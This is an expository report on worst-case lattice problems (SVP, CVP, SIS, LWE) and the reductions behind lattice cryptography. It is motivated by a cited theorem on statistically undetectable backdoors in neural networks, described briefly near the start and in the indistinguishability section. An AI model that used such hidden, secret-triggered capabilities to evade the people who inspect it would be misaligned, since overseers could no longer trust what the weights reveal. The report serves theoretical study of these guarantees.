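# Worst-case hardness of shortest vector problems on lattices as a basis for cryptographic guarantees in machine learning

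## Lattices, short vectors and what a worst-case assumption promises

A lattice is a regular grid of points in space. No one has found a fast way to solve several problems about lattices, most notably finding a short vector, and cryptographers base encryption and signature schemes on that difficulty. Peikert (2015), in *A Decade of Lattice Cryptography*, described the field as the use of "conjectured hard problems on point lattices" and listed apparent resistance to quantum attacks among its advantages. More recently, theorists have used the same problems in machine learning to prove that a trained model contains an ability that only one party can use.

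In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a theorem of this kind for a large class of networks. The trainer keeps a secret vector of whole numbers. Adding this vector to an input barely changes the network's output. Other people may read all the weights, but unless certain lattice problems are easy, no efficient algorithm will find them two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. To judge that condition, one has to know which lattice problems are meant, how easy they would have to be, and why their difficulty matters for a neural network.

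### Lattices and their bases

A lattice is the set of all sums of integer multiples of some linearly independent vectors, which are called a basis of the lattice. With (3,2) and (1,4) as the basis, the lattice contains (3,2) + (1,4) = (4,6) and 2·(3,2) − (1,4) = (5,0). It also contains (3,2) − (1,4) = (2,−2), which has length √8 ≈ 2.83. This is shorter than either basis vector (3.61 and 4.12), and no nonzero point of the lattice is closer to the origin.

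The same lattice has infinitely many other bases. The vectors (26,34) and (15,20) generate exactly the same points, because 3·(26,34) − 5·(15,20) = (3,2) and −4·(26,34) + 7·(15,20) = (1,4), and the long vectors are in turn whole-number combinations of the short ones. The long vectors have lengths of about 42.8 and 25 and point in almost the same direction, half a degree apart. In this basis, the shortest vector is 7·(26,34) − 12·(15,20), a combination that is hard to guess by looking. Cryptographers call a basis of long, nearly parallel vectors like this one bad.

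In two dimensions a bad basis is only a nuisance. Subtract from the longer vector whichever multiple of the shorter one leaves the least, swap the roles and repeat:

- (26,34) − 2·(15,20) = (−4,−6)
- (15,20) + 3·(−4,−6) = (3,2)
- (−4,−6) + 2·(3,2) = (2,−2)

Nothing can be shortened further, so the last line is the answer. In several hundred dimensions, a searcher must get several hundred coefficients right at once, and no known procedure of this sort is guaranteed to find a vector nearly as short as the shortest one in a reasonable time.

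The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find a shortest nonzero vector of a lattice, given a basis. Galbraith, in *Lattices and their applications in cryptography and cryptanalysis*, points out that the problem depends on the basis as well as the lattice. For example, someone given the basis (2,−2) and (3,2) already has a shortest vector, (2,−2).

### Approximate answers

Cryptography usually relies on approximate versions of the problem rather than the exact one. Let $\lambda_1$ be the length of a shortest nonzero vector. For an approximation factor $\gamma \ge 1$, any nonzero lattice vector of length at most $\gamma\lambda_1$ is a correct answer, so the problem gets easier as $\gamma$ grows. In the example, $\gamma = 2$ allows lengths up to 5.66, so (3,2), (1,4) and (5,0) are all correct.

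Proofs mostly use two variants. In GapSVP$_\gamma$ the input is a basis together with a length $R$, and Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, gives the standard definition:

$$\text{YES: } \lambda_1 \le R, \qquad \text{NO: } \lambda_1 > \gamma R.$$

Either answer is acceptable between the two thresholds. For the example lattice and $\gamma = 2$, the correct answer is YES at $R = 3$ and NO at $R = 1$, while $R = 2$ falls in the gap because the shortest vector's length, 2.83, lies between 2 and 4. An algorithm that finds short vectors within the factor $\gamma$ also solves GapSVP$_\gamma$, because comparing the length of its output with $\gamma R$ gives a correct answer. So if GapSVP$_\gamma$ is hard, finding those vectors is also hard.

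The other variant, the shortest independent vectors problem (SIVP), is to find $n$ linearly independent vectors in an $n$-dimensional lattice, with the longest at most $\gamma$ times the smallest possible length. In the example, (2,−2) and (3,2) solve it exactly.

In this report, an algorithm is efficient, and the problem it solves is easy, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length. The best known algorithms for exact SVP are far from efficient. Gao, Feng and Hu (2026), in *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in $2^{0.7314n+o(n)}$ Time*, improved the proven bound for classical computers to the one in their title. At $n = 400$, $n^3$ is 64 million steps, while $2^{0.7314n}$ is about $10^{88}$.

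### Reductions and NP-hardness

Complexity theorists usually compare how hard problems are using reductions, rather than proving outright that a problem is hard. A reduction is a procedure that turns any solver for one problem into a solver for another.

The closest vector problem (CVP) is a good example. Its input is a basis and a target point, and it asks for the lattice point nearest to the target. Suppose someone has a CVP solver and wants a shortest nonzero vector of the lattice with basis $b_1, \dots, b_n$. Using the origin as the target would only return the origin, so for each $i$ she doubles $b_i$, keeps the other basis vectors, and asks for the point of the resulting sublattice nearest to $b_i$. Subtracting the answer from $b_i$ gives a vector of the original lattice whose coefficient at $b_i$ is odd, so the vector is nonzero. A shortest vector $s$ must have an odd coefficient somewhere,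 since otherwise $s/2$ would be a shorter lattice vector. If that coefficient is at $b_i$, then $b_i - s$ lies in the $i$-th sublattice, at distance $\|s\|$ from $b_i$. The shortest of her $n$ differences is therefore a shortest vector. The same argument turns an approximate CVP solver into an approximate SVP solver with the same approximation factor, so SVP is no harder than CVP.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For GapSVP, the certificate is the short vector itself. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give efficient algorithms for all of NP. This would mean P = NP, which hardly any expert expects.

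Van Emde Boas conjectured in 1981 that SVP is NP-hard for ordinary Euclidean length. Ajtai proved it in 1998 using a randomised reduction. Micciancio extended the result to approximation within factors below √2, and Khot extended it to every constant factor. For more than two decades nobody could remove the randomness. *NP-hardness of SVP in Euclidean Space* (Wan, 2026) claims to do so for the exact problem, and a follow-up, *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* (Wan, 2026), claims to do so for approximation. Both are recent preprints and warrant some caution. The first version of the second paper relied on a published formula that turned out to be false, and Wan had to replace that part of the argument. Little in cryptography depends on the outcome, because the older randomised theorems already show that an efficient SVP algorithm would have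 consequences nearly as implausible as P = NP.

The size of the factor matters more here. Wan's reduction starts from a covering problem, in which one must cover a set with few of the available subsets. It builds a lattice that has an unusually short vector when a small exact cover exists and only long ones when every cover is large. The gap between short and long is small at first, and Wan enlarges it by taking tensor products of the lattice with itself. Kudria and Luo (2026) explain in *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding* that, in their own tensor construction, a product of order $r$ gains a factor proportional to $r$, while the dimension grows from $N$ to $N^r$. The method can therefore reach any constant factor, but a gap that grows like a power of the dimension would need a lattice too large to write down.

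Other techniques reach powers of the dimension, but for other notions of length. In the $\ell_p$ norm the length of $x$ is $(\sum_i |x_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and $p = 2$ gives Euclidean length. Hair and Sahai obtain a factor $n^\varepsilon$ for every $p$ above 2 in *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every $\ell_p$ Norm with $p>2$* (2026). Kudria and Luo adapt the method, and their analysis shows why it does not extend to $p = 2$. One of the quantities that limit the gap is $\kappa^{1-2/p}$, where $\kappa$ grows with the instance, and at $p = 2$ the exponent is zero. The best factor for Euclidean SVP is just short of a fixed power of $n$ and requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Hair and Sahai give a deterministic reduction of that kind in *Deterministic Hardness of Approximation For SVP in all Finite $\ell_p$ Norms* (2026).

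### The barrier at the square root of the dimension

NP-hardness probably cannot extend to the factors that cryptographers use. Aharonov and Regev showed in 2005 that at a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, the gap version of CVP has short certificates for both answers. The certificate for YES is the nearby lattice point, and the certificate for NO is a different object, equally quick to check, which proves that no lattice point lies near the target. By the reduction above, the same holds for SVP, because $n$ such NO certificates, one for each thinner lattice, prove that a lattice has no short vector. If a problem with short certificates for both answers were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have them too, and NP would equal coNP. Most theorists regard that as almost as unlikely as P = NP. Gao's version of this barrier applies to CVP at a factor of $c\sqrt{n}$ for every constant $c$ above roughly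 0.37.

For CVP, the hardness results now come right up to this line. Song (2026), in *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ and Binary Nearest Codeword*, proves that approximating CVP within a factor of $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard for every fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2. The previous record was $n^{1/400}$, from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Song's result is also a preprint, from August 2026. It does not carry over to SVP, because the reduction between the two problems goes from SVP to CVP.

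Most lattice cryptography assumes hardness at factors polynomial in $n$. For lattices without special structure, the standard security proofs start from factors of about $n$ or more, well beyond √n. A problem can have short proofs for both yes and no answers without anyone being able to find them, so the existence of such proofs does not make the problem easy. Stehlé (2022) reports in *Introduction to lattice cryptography* that every known algorithm, including quantum ones, takes time exponential in $n$ at polynomial factors, and that the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time only when the factor is roughly exponential. The machine-learning theorems assume hardness at polynomial factors beyond √n. The evidence for this assumption is that researchers have not found an efficient algorithm, and NP-hardness does not directly support it.

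### Every lattice, or the typical key

Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance, but particular instances may still be easy. For example, SVP is trivial for the lattice of all whole-number points, given with its standard basis. If an efficient algorithm solved SVP for 999,999 lattices in a million, the worst-case assumption could still hold, but a cryptosystem that used random lattices as keys would be insecure.

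Nobody knows how to recognise the hardest lattices, so a key generator draws random numbers and computes a key from them. The key is as safe as a typical draw. The designer therefore needs average-case hardness for the particular distribution used, meaning that no efficient algorithm can solve instances from it with more than negligible probability. Designers have chosen bad distributions before. Soliloquy, a lattice scheme from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, used keys of a special algebraic form, and its designers abandoned it after finding an efficient quantum attack on that form. Galbraith's *Challenges for lattice cryptography* cites Peikert's commentary on this case and repeats its warning that the freedom to generate random instances gives designers many ways to make a scheme insecure.

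Planting a secret also changes the distribution of lattices, often producing one vector far shorter than any in other directions. Kudria and Luo show that SVP stays NP-hard, under randomised reductions, even when every vector in another direction is guaranteed to be longer by a given constant factor, however large. Earlier results for the Euclidean norm covered only factors that shrink towards 1 as the dimension grows. The new result is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns the worst case and does not show that SVP is hard on the distribution of lattices that planting a secret produces.

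Symmetry raises a similar worry, since cryptographers like to use lattices with extra algebraic structure for speed. Exact SVP remains NP-hard for some of these lattices. Wan (2026), in *Euclidean SVP is NP-hard for Cyclic Lattices*, proves this for lattices unchanged by cyclic shifts of their coordinates, and *SVP Is NP-Hard for Some Rank-2 Cyclotomic Modules* (2026) proves it for another structured family. Wan notes that the cyclic theorem does not establish average-case hardness or provide a security proof for any scheme.

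Lattice cryptography can base the hardness of random instances on worst-case hardness, which few other branches of cryptography can do. For certain distributions, chiefly those of the short integer solution problem (SIS) and learning with errors (LWE), any algorithm that solves random instances can be converted into one that solves approximate problems on every lattice. If no efficient algorithm can solve those approximate problems on every lattice, then a typical key is hard to break, and the designer does not need to argue this separately.

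This result and the NP-hardness results do not together show that breaking a lattice scheme would prove P = NP. The NP-hardness results reduce NP problems to GapSVP at constant factors, while the reduction to random problems starts from GapSVP at polynomial factors. Hardness at a small factor does not imply hardness at a larger one, and the theorem of Aharonov and Regev makes it unlikely that the two reductions can be connected.

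### What a proof by reduction gives

A security proof works like the CVP example, with a hypothetical adversary as the solver. Suppose an efficient algorithm A could use a network's public weights to find what only the holder of the secret is supposed to find. The prover then constructs an algorithm B that takes any lattice, generates from it an object with the same distribution as a genuine key, runs A on that object, and converts the output into an answer about the original lattice. If A is fast and succeeds often enough, B is fast and solves the lattice problem on every input. Assuming that no such B exists, A cannot exist either.

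"Often enough" needs a definition. A probability is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$; Bogdanov and colleagues write this as $1/n^{\omega(1)}$. The reason for drawing the line there is repetition. If A succeeds with probability $1/n^c$ on freshly randomised versions of the same lattice, and B can check the answers, then B can run it $t \cdot n^c$ times. All the runs fail together with probability

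$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^c}\right)^{t\,n^c} \le e^{-t},$$

which is below one in twenty thousand already at $t = 10$. An adversary who succeeds once in $n^5$ attempts is thus, for the theory, as good as one who always succeeds. Against a success rate of $2^{-n}$ no polynomial number of repetitions helps.

Every guarantee of this kind depends on the assumption that GapSVP or SIVP at polynomial factors has no efficient algorithm. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also establish P ≠ NP. Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish the assumption, because at these factors the problems are probably not NP-hard. If someone published a fast algorithm, the theorems would still be true but would no longer guarantee security. The reduction is useful because any efficient attack on this particular network would also give an efficient algorithm for a problem that many people have tried to solve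 for its own sake. A user of the scheme therefore does not have to consider separately whether this network has a weakness of its own.

### Two kinds of indistinguishability

Claims about hidden abilities usually come with a second claim, that an outsider cannot tell the doctored object from an honestly produced one. In this literature, "cannot tell" has two meanings, and only one of them involves computational hardness.

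The statistical meaning uses total variation distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\Delta(P,Q) = \max_T |P(T) - Q(T)| = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

where $T$ ranges over all possible sets of outcomes, in other words over all yes-or-no tests. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are at distance 0.01. Somebody who sees one toss of a coin picked at random from the two, and guesses which it was, will be right at most 50.5% of the time, whatever computer she owns. More data would help her, since ten thousand tosses separate the coins fairly well, but a published model is a single draw.

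Computational indistinguishability is a weaker requirement, that every polynomial-time test have only a negligible advantage. Two distributions can meet it while being almost completely different. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random string of $n$ bits to $2n$ bits has at most $2^n$ possible outputs among $2^{2n}$ strings. A truly random string is one of them with probability at most $2^{-n}$, so the total variation distance between the generator's output and a truly random string is at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, nearly the maximum. An observer with unlimited time can list all the outputs and almost never be wrong, but if the generator is secure, an efficient observer does only negligibly better than guessing.

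Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability in the statistical sense, so that half of their theorem needs no assumption about lattices and would hold even after a breakthrough in algorithms. The other half, that outsiders cannot match what the trainer can do with the secret vector, must be computational, because the vector's entries are whole numbers from a bounded range and anyone with enough time could try every possible vector.

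## How worst-case lattice problems are turned into random ones

A proof by reduction needs an algorithm that turns an arbitrary lattice into something that looks just like a random key. Miklós Ajtai found the first such algorithm in 1996. His *Generating Hard Instances of the Short Basis Problem* restated the result a few years later. It described a class of random lattices in which no efficient algorithm finds a short vector with noticeable probability, provided that certain worst-case lattice problems have no efficient solution. Whoever generates such a lattice can plant a short vector in it at the same time.

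Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues observe in *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) that nearly all later lattice cryptography uses either SIS or LWE. SIS goes back to Ajtai, and Oded Regev introduced LWE in 2005.

### Short integer solutions

An instance of SIS is a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, whose entries are independent random numbers from 0 to $q-1$. The task is to find a vector $x$ of $m$ whole numbers with

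$$Ax \equiv 0 \pmod q, \qquad x \neq 0, \qquad \|x\| \le \beta.$$

Without the length limit $\beta$ the problem is trivial, since $(q,0,\dots,0)$ is a solution. If $q = 13$ and the columns are (3,8), (5,11), (9,2) and (1,9), adding the first, second and fourth and subtracting the third gives (0,26). This is zero modulo 13, so $x = (1,1,-1,1)$ is a solution of length 2.

A short solution must exist if $A$ has enough columns. There are $2^m$ vectors of zeros and ones but only $q^n$ possible values of $Ax$ modulo $q$, so once $m$ exceeds $n\log_2 q$, two of these vectors have the same image. Their difference is a solution with entries −1, 0 and 1 and length at most $\sqrt m$. For such $m$, the map from $x$ to $Ax$ modulo $q$ also compresses its inputs, so it can serve as a hash function. Anyone who finds two inputs with the same output has also found an SIS solution. *Collision-Free Hashing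 from Lattice Problems*, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi, uses this fact to show that Ajtai's construction gives a hash function whose collisions are infeasible to find.

The set of all solutions of $Ax \equiv 0$ is a lattice, because sums and differences of solutions are also solutions. SIS is therefore an approximate shortest vector problem on a random lattice of this kind.

### Ajtai's reduction

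Suppose an algorithm solves SIS on a noticeable fraction of random matrices. A reduction can use this algorithm on an arbitrary lattice $L$, starting with only $n$ long, linearly independent vectors in $L$. It turns $L$ into matrices that look random, then converts the algorithm's solutions into shorter vectors of $L$. The steps below follow Micciancio and Regev's 2004 version, which sharpened Ajtai's proof by using Gaussian noise.

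The noise has to hide the lattice. Imagine a Gaussian bump centred on every lattice point. Narrow bumps leave the points visible, while wide ones overlap until their sum is almost flat. A Gaussian of width $r$ has density proportional to $e^{-\pi\|x\|^2/r^2}$, which means a standard deviation of about $0.4r$ in each coordinate. The smoothing parameter $\eta_\varepsilon(L)$ is the width at which the sum becomes flat up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Its exact definition uses the dual lattice $L^*$, the set of all vectors whose inner product with every vector of $L$ is a whole number: $\eta_\varepsilon(L)$ is the smallest $r$ for which

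$$\sum_{w \in L^*,\, w \ne 0} e^{-\pi r^2 \|w\|^2} \le \varepsilon .$$

Noise at least this wide, taken modulo the lattice, is within total variation distance $\varepsilon/2$ of uniform. The integers are their own dual, so for them the sum is about $2e^{-\pi r^2}$ at width $r$. The distance from uniform is therefore at most about 0.04 at width 1, 3.5 in a million at width 2, and one in two trillion at width 3.

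To illustrate the arithmetic in one dimension, let $L$ be the multiples of 5, let 60 be the only lattice vector the prover knows, and let $q = 6$.

1. She cuts the interval from 0 to 60 into six pieces of length 10, numbered 0 to 5.
2. She picks random lattice points, say 15, 35 and 40, and adds noise of 3, −4 and 2. The blurred points are 18, 31 and 42, which lie in pieces 1, 3 and 4.
3. She gives the solver the piece numbers (1, 3, 4). They are almost uniform modulo 6, because the blurred points are almost uniform on the interval.
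4. The solver returns (1, 1, −1), since 1 + 3 − 4 = 0.
5. She applies the same combination to the original lattice points and gets 15 + 35 − 40 = 10, a lattice vector six times shorter than 60.

The result had to be small because the left ends of the three pieces cancel (10 + 30 − 40 = 0), leaving only the noise and the positions within the pieces, which are both small compared with 60.

In $n$ dimensions, the long vectors span a cell, which the prover cuts into $q^n$ pieces. The position of each blurred point is now a vector $a_i$ of $n$ numbers modulo $q$, and $m$ such vectors form the columns of the matrix $A$. Write $y_i$ for the noise and $r_i$ for the offset from the corner of the piece. If the solver returns $x$, the corners add up to a whole-number combination of the known vectors. The prover subtracts this combination, and what is left is the lattice vector

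$$z = \sum_i x_i (r_i - y_i).$$

If $q$ is a large enough polynomial, the pieces are so small that the offsets add little to the length of $z$. The noise adds about $\beta\sqrt n\,\eta_\varepsilon(L)$. As long as the longest known vector is several times longer than this, $z$ is at most half as long as that vector, so the reduction can replace the old vectors with new ones like $z$ and repeat.

She also needs $z$ to be nonzero and to point in new directions, and the blurring helps with this too. A blurred point could have come from any of several nearby lattice points, and the solver's input contains no information about which one it was. Even a solver designed to be as unhelpful as possible therefore cannot force the results to be zero or to lie in a single hyperplane. She can easily recognise a wrong answer, so if the solver often fails, she draws fresh noise and tries again.

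The process stops at vectors of length about $\beta\sqrt n\,\eta_\varepsilon(L)$. The smoothing parameter $\eta_\varepsilon(L)$ is only a logarithmic factor above the smallest length that $n$ linearly independent lattice vectors can have, so when $\beta$ is around $\sqrt m$, this solves SIVP within a factor of $\tilde O(n)$, where the tilde omits powers of $\log n$. GapSVP can then be solved within the same factor.

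*Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (2022) lowers the factor for GapSVP to $\tilde O(\sqrt n)$ by improving one step of this proof. The improvement requires assuming that approximating the shortest length to within this factor takes $2^{\varepsilon n}$ time for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$. This is stronger than assuming that it takes more than polynomial time.

### Learning with errors

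Regev (2024), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, the current text of the 2005 paper, starts from a system of linear equations with small mistakes in it. There is a secret vector $s$ of $n$ numbers modulo $q$. Each sample consists of a uniformly random vector $a_i$ and the number

$$b_i = \langle a_i, s\rangle + e_i \bmod q,$$

where $e_i$ is a small random error. Search LWE is the task of finding $s$. Decision LWE is the task of telling such samples from pairs $(a_i, u_i)$ in which $u_i$ is uniformly random.

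For an example with $n = 2$ and $q = 23$, let every error be −1, 0 or 1 and let someone publish four equations for $s = (s_1, s_2)$:

- $2s_1 + 5s_2 \approx 21$
- $7s_1 + s_2 \approx 12$
- $9s_1 + 14s_2 \approx 18$
- $11s_1 + 6s_2 \approx 18$

Solving the first two equations as if they were exact gives (20,10). This is wrong, because it makes the left sides of the third and fourth equations 21 and 4, instead of 18 for both. The secret is (4,7), which makes the four left sides 20, 12, 19 and 17. A single error of 1 in the first equation changed the answer from (4,7) to (20,10).

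With two unknowns, the secret can be found by trying all nine combinations of errors in the first two equations. Three of the resulting candidates also fit the third equation, and only (4,7) fits the fourth. With 500 unknowns there are $3^{500}$ combinations, more than $10^{238}$. Elimination over many equations does not help, because adding equations also adds their errors. Regev shows that for $q = 2$, combining about $n$ equations gives a guess for one bit of the secret that is better than chance by only an exponentially small margin.

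Decision LWE is as hard as search LWE when $q$ is a prime of polynomial size, even though it asks for one bit instead of a whole vector. An algorithm that solves the decision version can be used to find the secret one coordinate at a time. To find the first coordinate $s_1$, guess that it equals $k$. For each sample, pick a random $t$ modulo $q$, add $t$ to the first coordinate of $a_i$ and add $tk$ to $b_i$. If the guess is right, the new pair is a genuine LWE sample for the same secret. If it is wrong, the new $b_i$ differs from that of a genuine sample by $t(k - s_1)$, which is uniformly random because $q$ is prime, so the pair is uniform. The decision algorithm distinguishes the two cases, so finding all $n$ coordinates takes at most $q$ guesses each. In the example this is at most 46 tests, compared with 529 possible secrets.

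Succeeding only on certain secrets doesn't help an attacker either. Adding $\langle a_i, t\rangle$ to every $b_i$ for a random vector $t$ changes the secret from $s$ to $s + t$, so anyone can turn a fixed secret into a uniformly random one, and recover the original by subtracting $t$.

### Regev's reduction

Regev's theorem concerns Gaussian errors of width $\alpha q$, where the noise rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If

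$$\alpha q > 2\sqrt n,$$

then an efficient LWE solver yields an efficient quantum algorithm that solves GapSVP and SIVP on every $n$-dimensional lattice within a factor of $\tilde O(n/\alpha)$. For his encryption scheme Regev takes $q$ around $n^2$ and $\alpha = 1/(\sqrt n \log^2 n)$, which gives a factor of $\tilde O(n^{1.5})$.

The proof uses lattice points drawn from a discrete Gaussian of width $r$, in which each point $y$ of $L$ has probability proportional to $e^{-\pi\|y\|^2/r^2}$. For widths above the smoothing parameter, such points have length about $r\sqrt n$, so sampling at a small width produces short vectors. Sampling is easy at an exponentially large width, so Regev's algorithm starts there. It then runs $3n$ rounds, each of which uses a batch of points sampled at width $r$ to make a batch of the same size at less than half the width. The batch size must stay constant because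 if each round returned only half as many points as it used, the first batch would have to be exponentially large.

Each round has a classical half, which uses the LWE solver to find close points in the dual lattice. Let $x$ be a target near an unknown dual vector $w$, and let $y$ be one of the sampled points. Then

$$\langle x, y\rangle = \langle w, y\rangle + \langle x - w, y\rangle .$$

The first term on the right is an integer, equal in suitable bases to the inner product of the coordinates of $y$ and $w$. The second term is small because $x - w$ is short. Reducing the equation modulo $q$ gives an LWE sample in which the coordinates of $y$ are $a_i$, the coordinates of $w$ are the secret, and the second term is the error.

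The equations in the example above arise this way. Let $L$ be the lattice of points in the plane with whole-number coordinates, which is its own dual, and let the target be $x = (4.02, 7.02)$, close to $w = (4,7)$. The sampled point $y = (25,28)$ has coordinates (2,5) modulo 23. Its inner product with $x$ is 297.06, or 21.06 modulo 23, which rounds to 21. The coordinates (2,5) and the value 21 give the first equation. The points (7,1), (−37,−9) and (34,6) give the other three.

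The solver works only if its input has the right distribution. The coordinates of $y$ modulo $q$ are nearly uniform as long as $r/q$ exceeds the smoothing parameter, for the same reason as in Ajtai's reduction. The errors are nearly Gaussian, with a width of $r$ times the distance from $x$ to $w$, and Regev adds a little noise to give them the required distribution. Since the solver handles errors up to width $\alpha q$, the method finds the nearest dual vector for every target within distance $\alpha q/r$ of the dual lattice. Without the solver, the sampled points would help only up to a distance of roughly $1/r$.

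The solver returns the coordinates of $w$ only modulo $q$. Subtracting the dual vector with those coordinates and dividing by $q$ gives a new target that is $q$ times closer to the dual lattice. After about $n$ repetitions, the target is close enough for simple rounding to find the dual vector nearest to it.

The other half of the round uses the ability to find close dual vectors to find shorter vectors of $L$, and Regev's reduction needs a quantum computer for this step. On an ordinary computer the ability seems useless, because the only evident way to make a point near the dual lattice is to choose a dual vector and perturb it, and then the close dual vector is already known.

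Recomputing a known answer is useful on a quantum computer because it lets the computer erase the stored copy. Regev prepares a superposition of pairs $(w, w + z)$, where $w$ is a dual vector and $z$ is Gaussian, and wants to keep only $w + z$. Quantum operations are reversible, so he can clear the register holding $w$ only if $w$ can be computed from $w + z$, which is done by finding the dual vector nearest to $w + z$. A quantum Fourier transform then turns the remaining superposition into one over the points of $L$, and measuring it gives a random lattice point from a distribution of some new width $r'$.

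The condition on noise, modulus and dimension comes from this step. For output of width $r'$ the perturbations have length up to about $\sqrt n/r'$, and the classical half works up to distance $\alpha q/r$. Setting the two equal gives

$$r' = r \cdot \frac{\sqrt n}{\alpha q},$$

which is less than $r/2$ exactly when $\alpha q > 2\sqrt n$. With less noise than that, the new points would not be enough shorter than the old ones. At $n = 500$ the errors need a width of at least 45, or a standard deviation of about 18. The theorem also leaves out small moduli such as $q = 2$, and Regev remarks that this might mean the problem is easier there than people believe.

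An efficient LWE attack on an ordinary computer would thus refute only the conjecture that quantum computers cannot efficiently approximate short lattice vectors. The evidence for this conjecture in 2005 was that no known quantum algorithm beat the classical ones on lattice problems. Regev wrote in a footnote that, if forced to guess, he would say it was true.

### Doing without the quantum step

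Peikert (2008), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems from the Worst-Case Shortest Vector Problem*, found a classical use for a solver whose answers are already known, which is to test whether it succeeds. The reduction picks a random lattice point $v$, adds noise, and asks the solver to recover $v$. If the lattice has no short nonzero vectors, $v$ is the only plausible origin of the noisy point and the solver finds it. If the lattice has a nonzero vector $u$ much shorter than the noise, $v$ and $v + u$ are about equally plausible, and no algorithm can reliably tell which one was chosen. Repeating the test therefore solves GapSVP, with consistent success indicating that the shortest nonzero vector is long and frequent failure that it is short.

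In the second case, the solver receives input that does not follow the LWE distribution, so its behaviour is unpredictable. This does not undermine the reduction, because even an algorithm with unlimited computing power could not recover information that the noise has destroyed.

The approximation factor depends on the noise in essentially the same way as in Regev's theorem, but the modulus must be about $2^n$. Regev obtains narrow Gaussian samples by repeating his round many times. Peikert's reduction has only one round, and the quality of its samples depends on the basis that a standard polynomial-time algorithm can compute, which may be exponentially worse than the best one. The large modulus compensates for this, but every number in a key then takes $n$ bits, and the keys of his encryption scheme grow from about $n^2$ to about $n^4$ bits. The reduction also does not cover SIVP. Peikert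 can use small moduli if he starts from a variant of GapSVP whose inputs come with an unusually good basis, but Brakerski and his coauthors consider the hardness of that variant "arguably as debatable" as that of LWE.

Brakerski and colleagues reduced the modulus to polynomial size by converting the LWE samples. Multiplying a number modulo a large $q$ by $p/q$ and rounding the result gives a number modulo a small $p$. For example, 437 modulo 1000 becomes 4.37, which rounds to 4 modulo 10. An entry of the secret then multiplies the rounding error of 0.37. If that entry is 800, the error grows to 296, far more than the modulus of 10, but if it is 0 or 1, the error stays below 1. So they first convert LWE into a version whose secret contains only zeros and ones. To keep the same number of possible secrets, the dimension must rise from $n$ to about $n\log_2 q$. They also randomise the rounding,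 since plain rounding would leave traces in the distribution.

For $q = 2^n$, the new dimension is $n^2$. If $n$ instead denotes the new dimension, their theorem shows that LWE in dimension $n$ with a polynomial modulus is at least as hard as GapSVP in dimension $\sqrt n$. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) extends this guarantee to continuous LWE, the version with Gaussian vectors, with the same drop in dimension.

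The conversion also works the other way, reducing the dimension while increasing the modulus. The hardness of LWE therefore depends essentially on $n\log_2 q$, the number of bits in the secret. LWE with a single unknown and a modulus of $2^n$ is about as hard as LWE with $n$ unknowns and a polynomial modulus.

Brakerski and colleagues left open whether the drop in dimension from $n$ to $\sqrt n$ is a weakness of the proof or of LWE. They note that a classical algorithm could conceivably solve LWE in time $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$. This would not contradict their theorem, because known algorithms already solve lattice problems in dimension $\sqrt n$ that fast. But combined with Regev's reduction, such an algorithm would give a $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$-time quantum algorithm for $n$-dimensional lattices, which would be a major advance.

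The reductions compare as follows.

| Random problem | Reduction | Worst-case problem | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Ajtai, improved by Micciancio and Regev | GapSVP and SIVP, dimension $n$ | $\tilde O(n)$ | polynomial modulus, classical |
| SIS | *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* | GapSVP, dimension $n$ | $\tilde O(\sqrt n)$ | must be hard even in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ time |
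| LWE | Regev | GapSVP and SIVP, dimension $n$ | $\tilde O(n/\alpha)$ | quantum reduction |
| LWE | Peikert | GapSVP, dimension $n$ | $\tilde O(n/\alpha)$ | exponential modulus |
| LWE | Brakerski and colleagues | GapSVP, dimension $\sqrt n$ | polynomial in $n$ | smaller lattice dimension |

### Loose reductions

These theorems describe what happens as $n$ grows without bound, but a user has a fixed $n$. For that $n$, a reduction supports security only if the lattice algorithm it builds from an attack would be faster than known algorithms. Cryptographers call the loss in efficiency from the attack to the lattice algorithm the tightness gap.

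In Regev's reduction, solving the lattice problem can take far more work than the LWE attack it relies on. The reduction runs $3n$ rounds, each producing at least $n$ new points, and each point takes about $n$ calls to the LWE solver. At $n = 1000$ this makes about three billion calls, even if the solver always recovers the secret. If the attack can only distinguish LWE samples from random ones, with an advantage of $2^{-20}$, each test needs around $2^{40}$ repetitions, and with $q = n^2$ there are up to a billion tests for every secret. The lattice algorithm would then run the attack about $10^{30}$ times. If known methods solve the lattice problem faster than that, the attack is consistent with the problem's assumed hardness.

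The classical theorem is even weaker at such sizes. It shows that LWE in dimension 1024 is at least as hard as a lattice problem in dimension 32. In dimension 32, the proven bound of $2^{0.7314n}$ for exact SVP is about 11 million, ignoring lower-order terms, so that problem is too easy to provide any protection.

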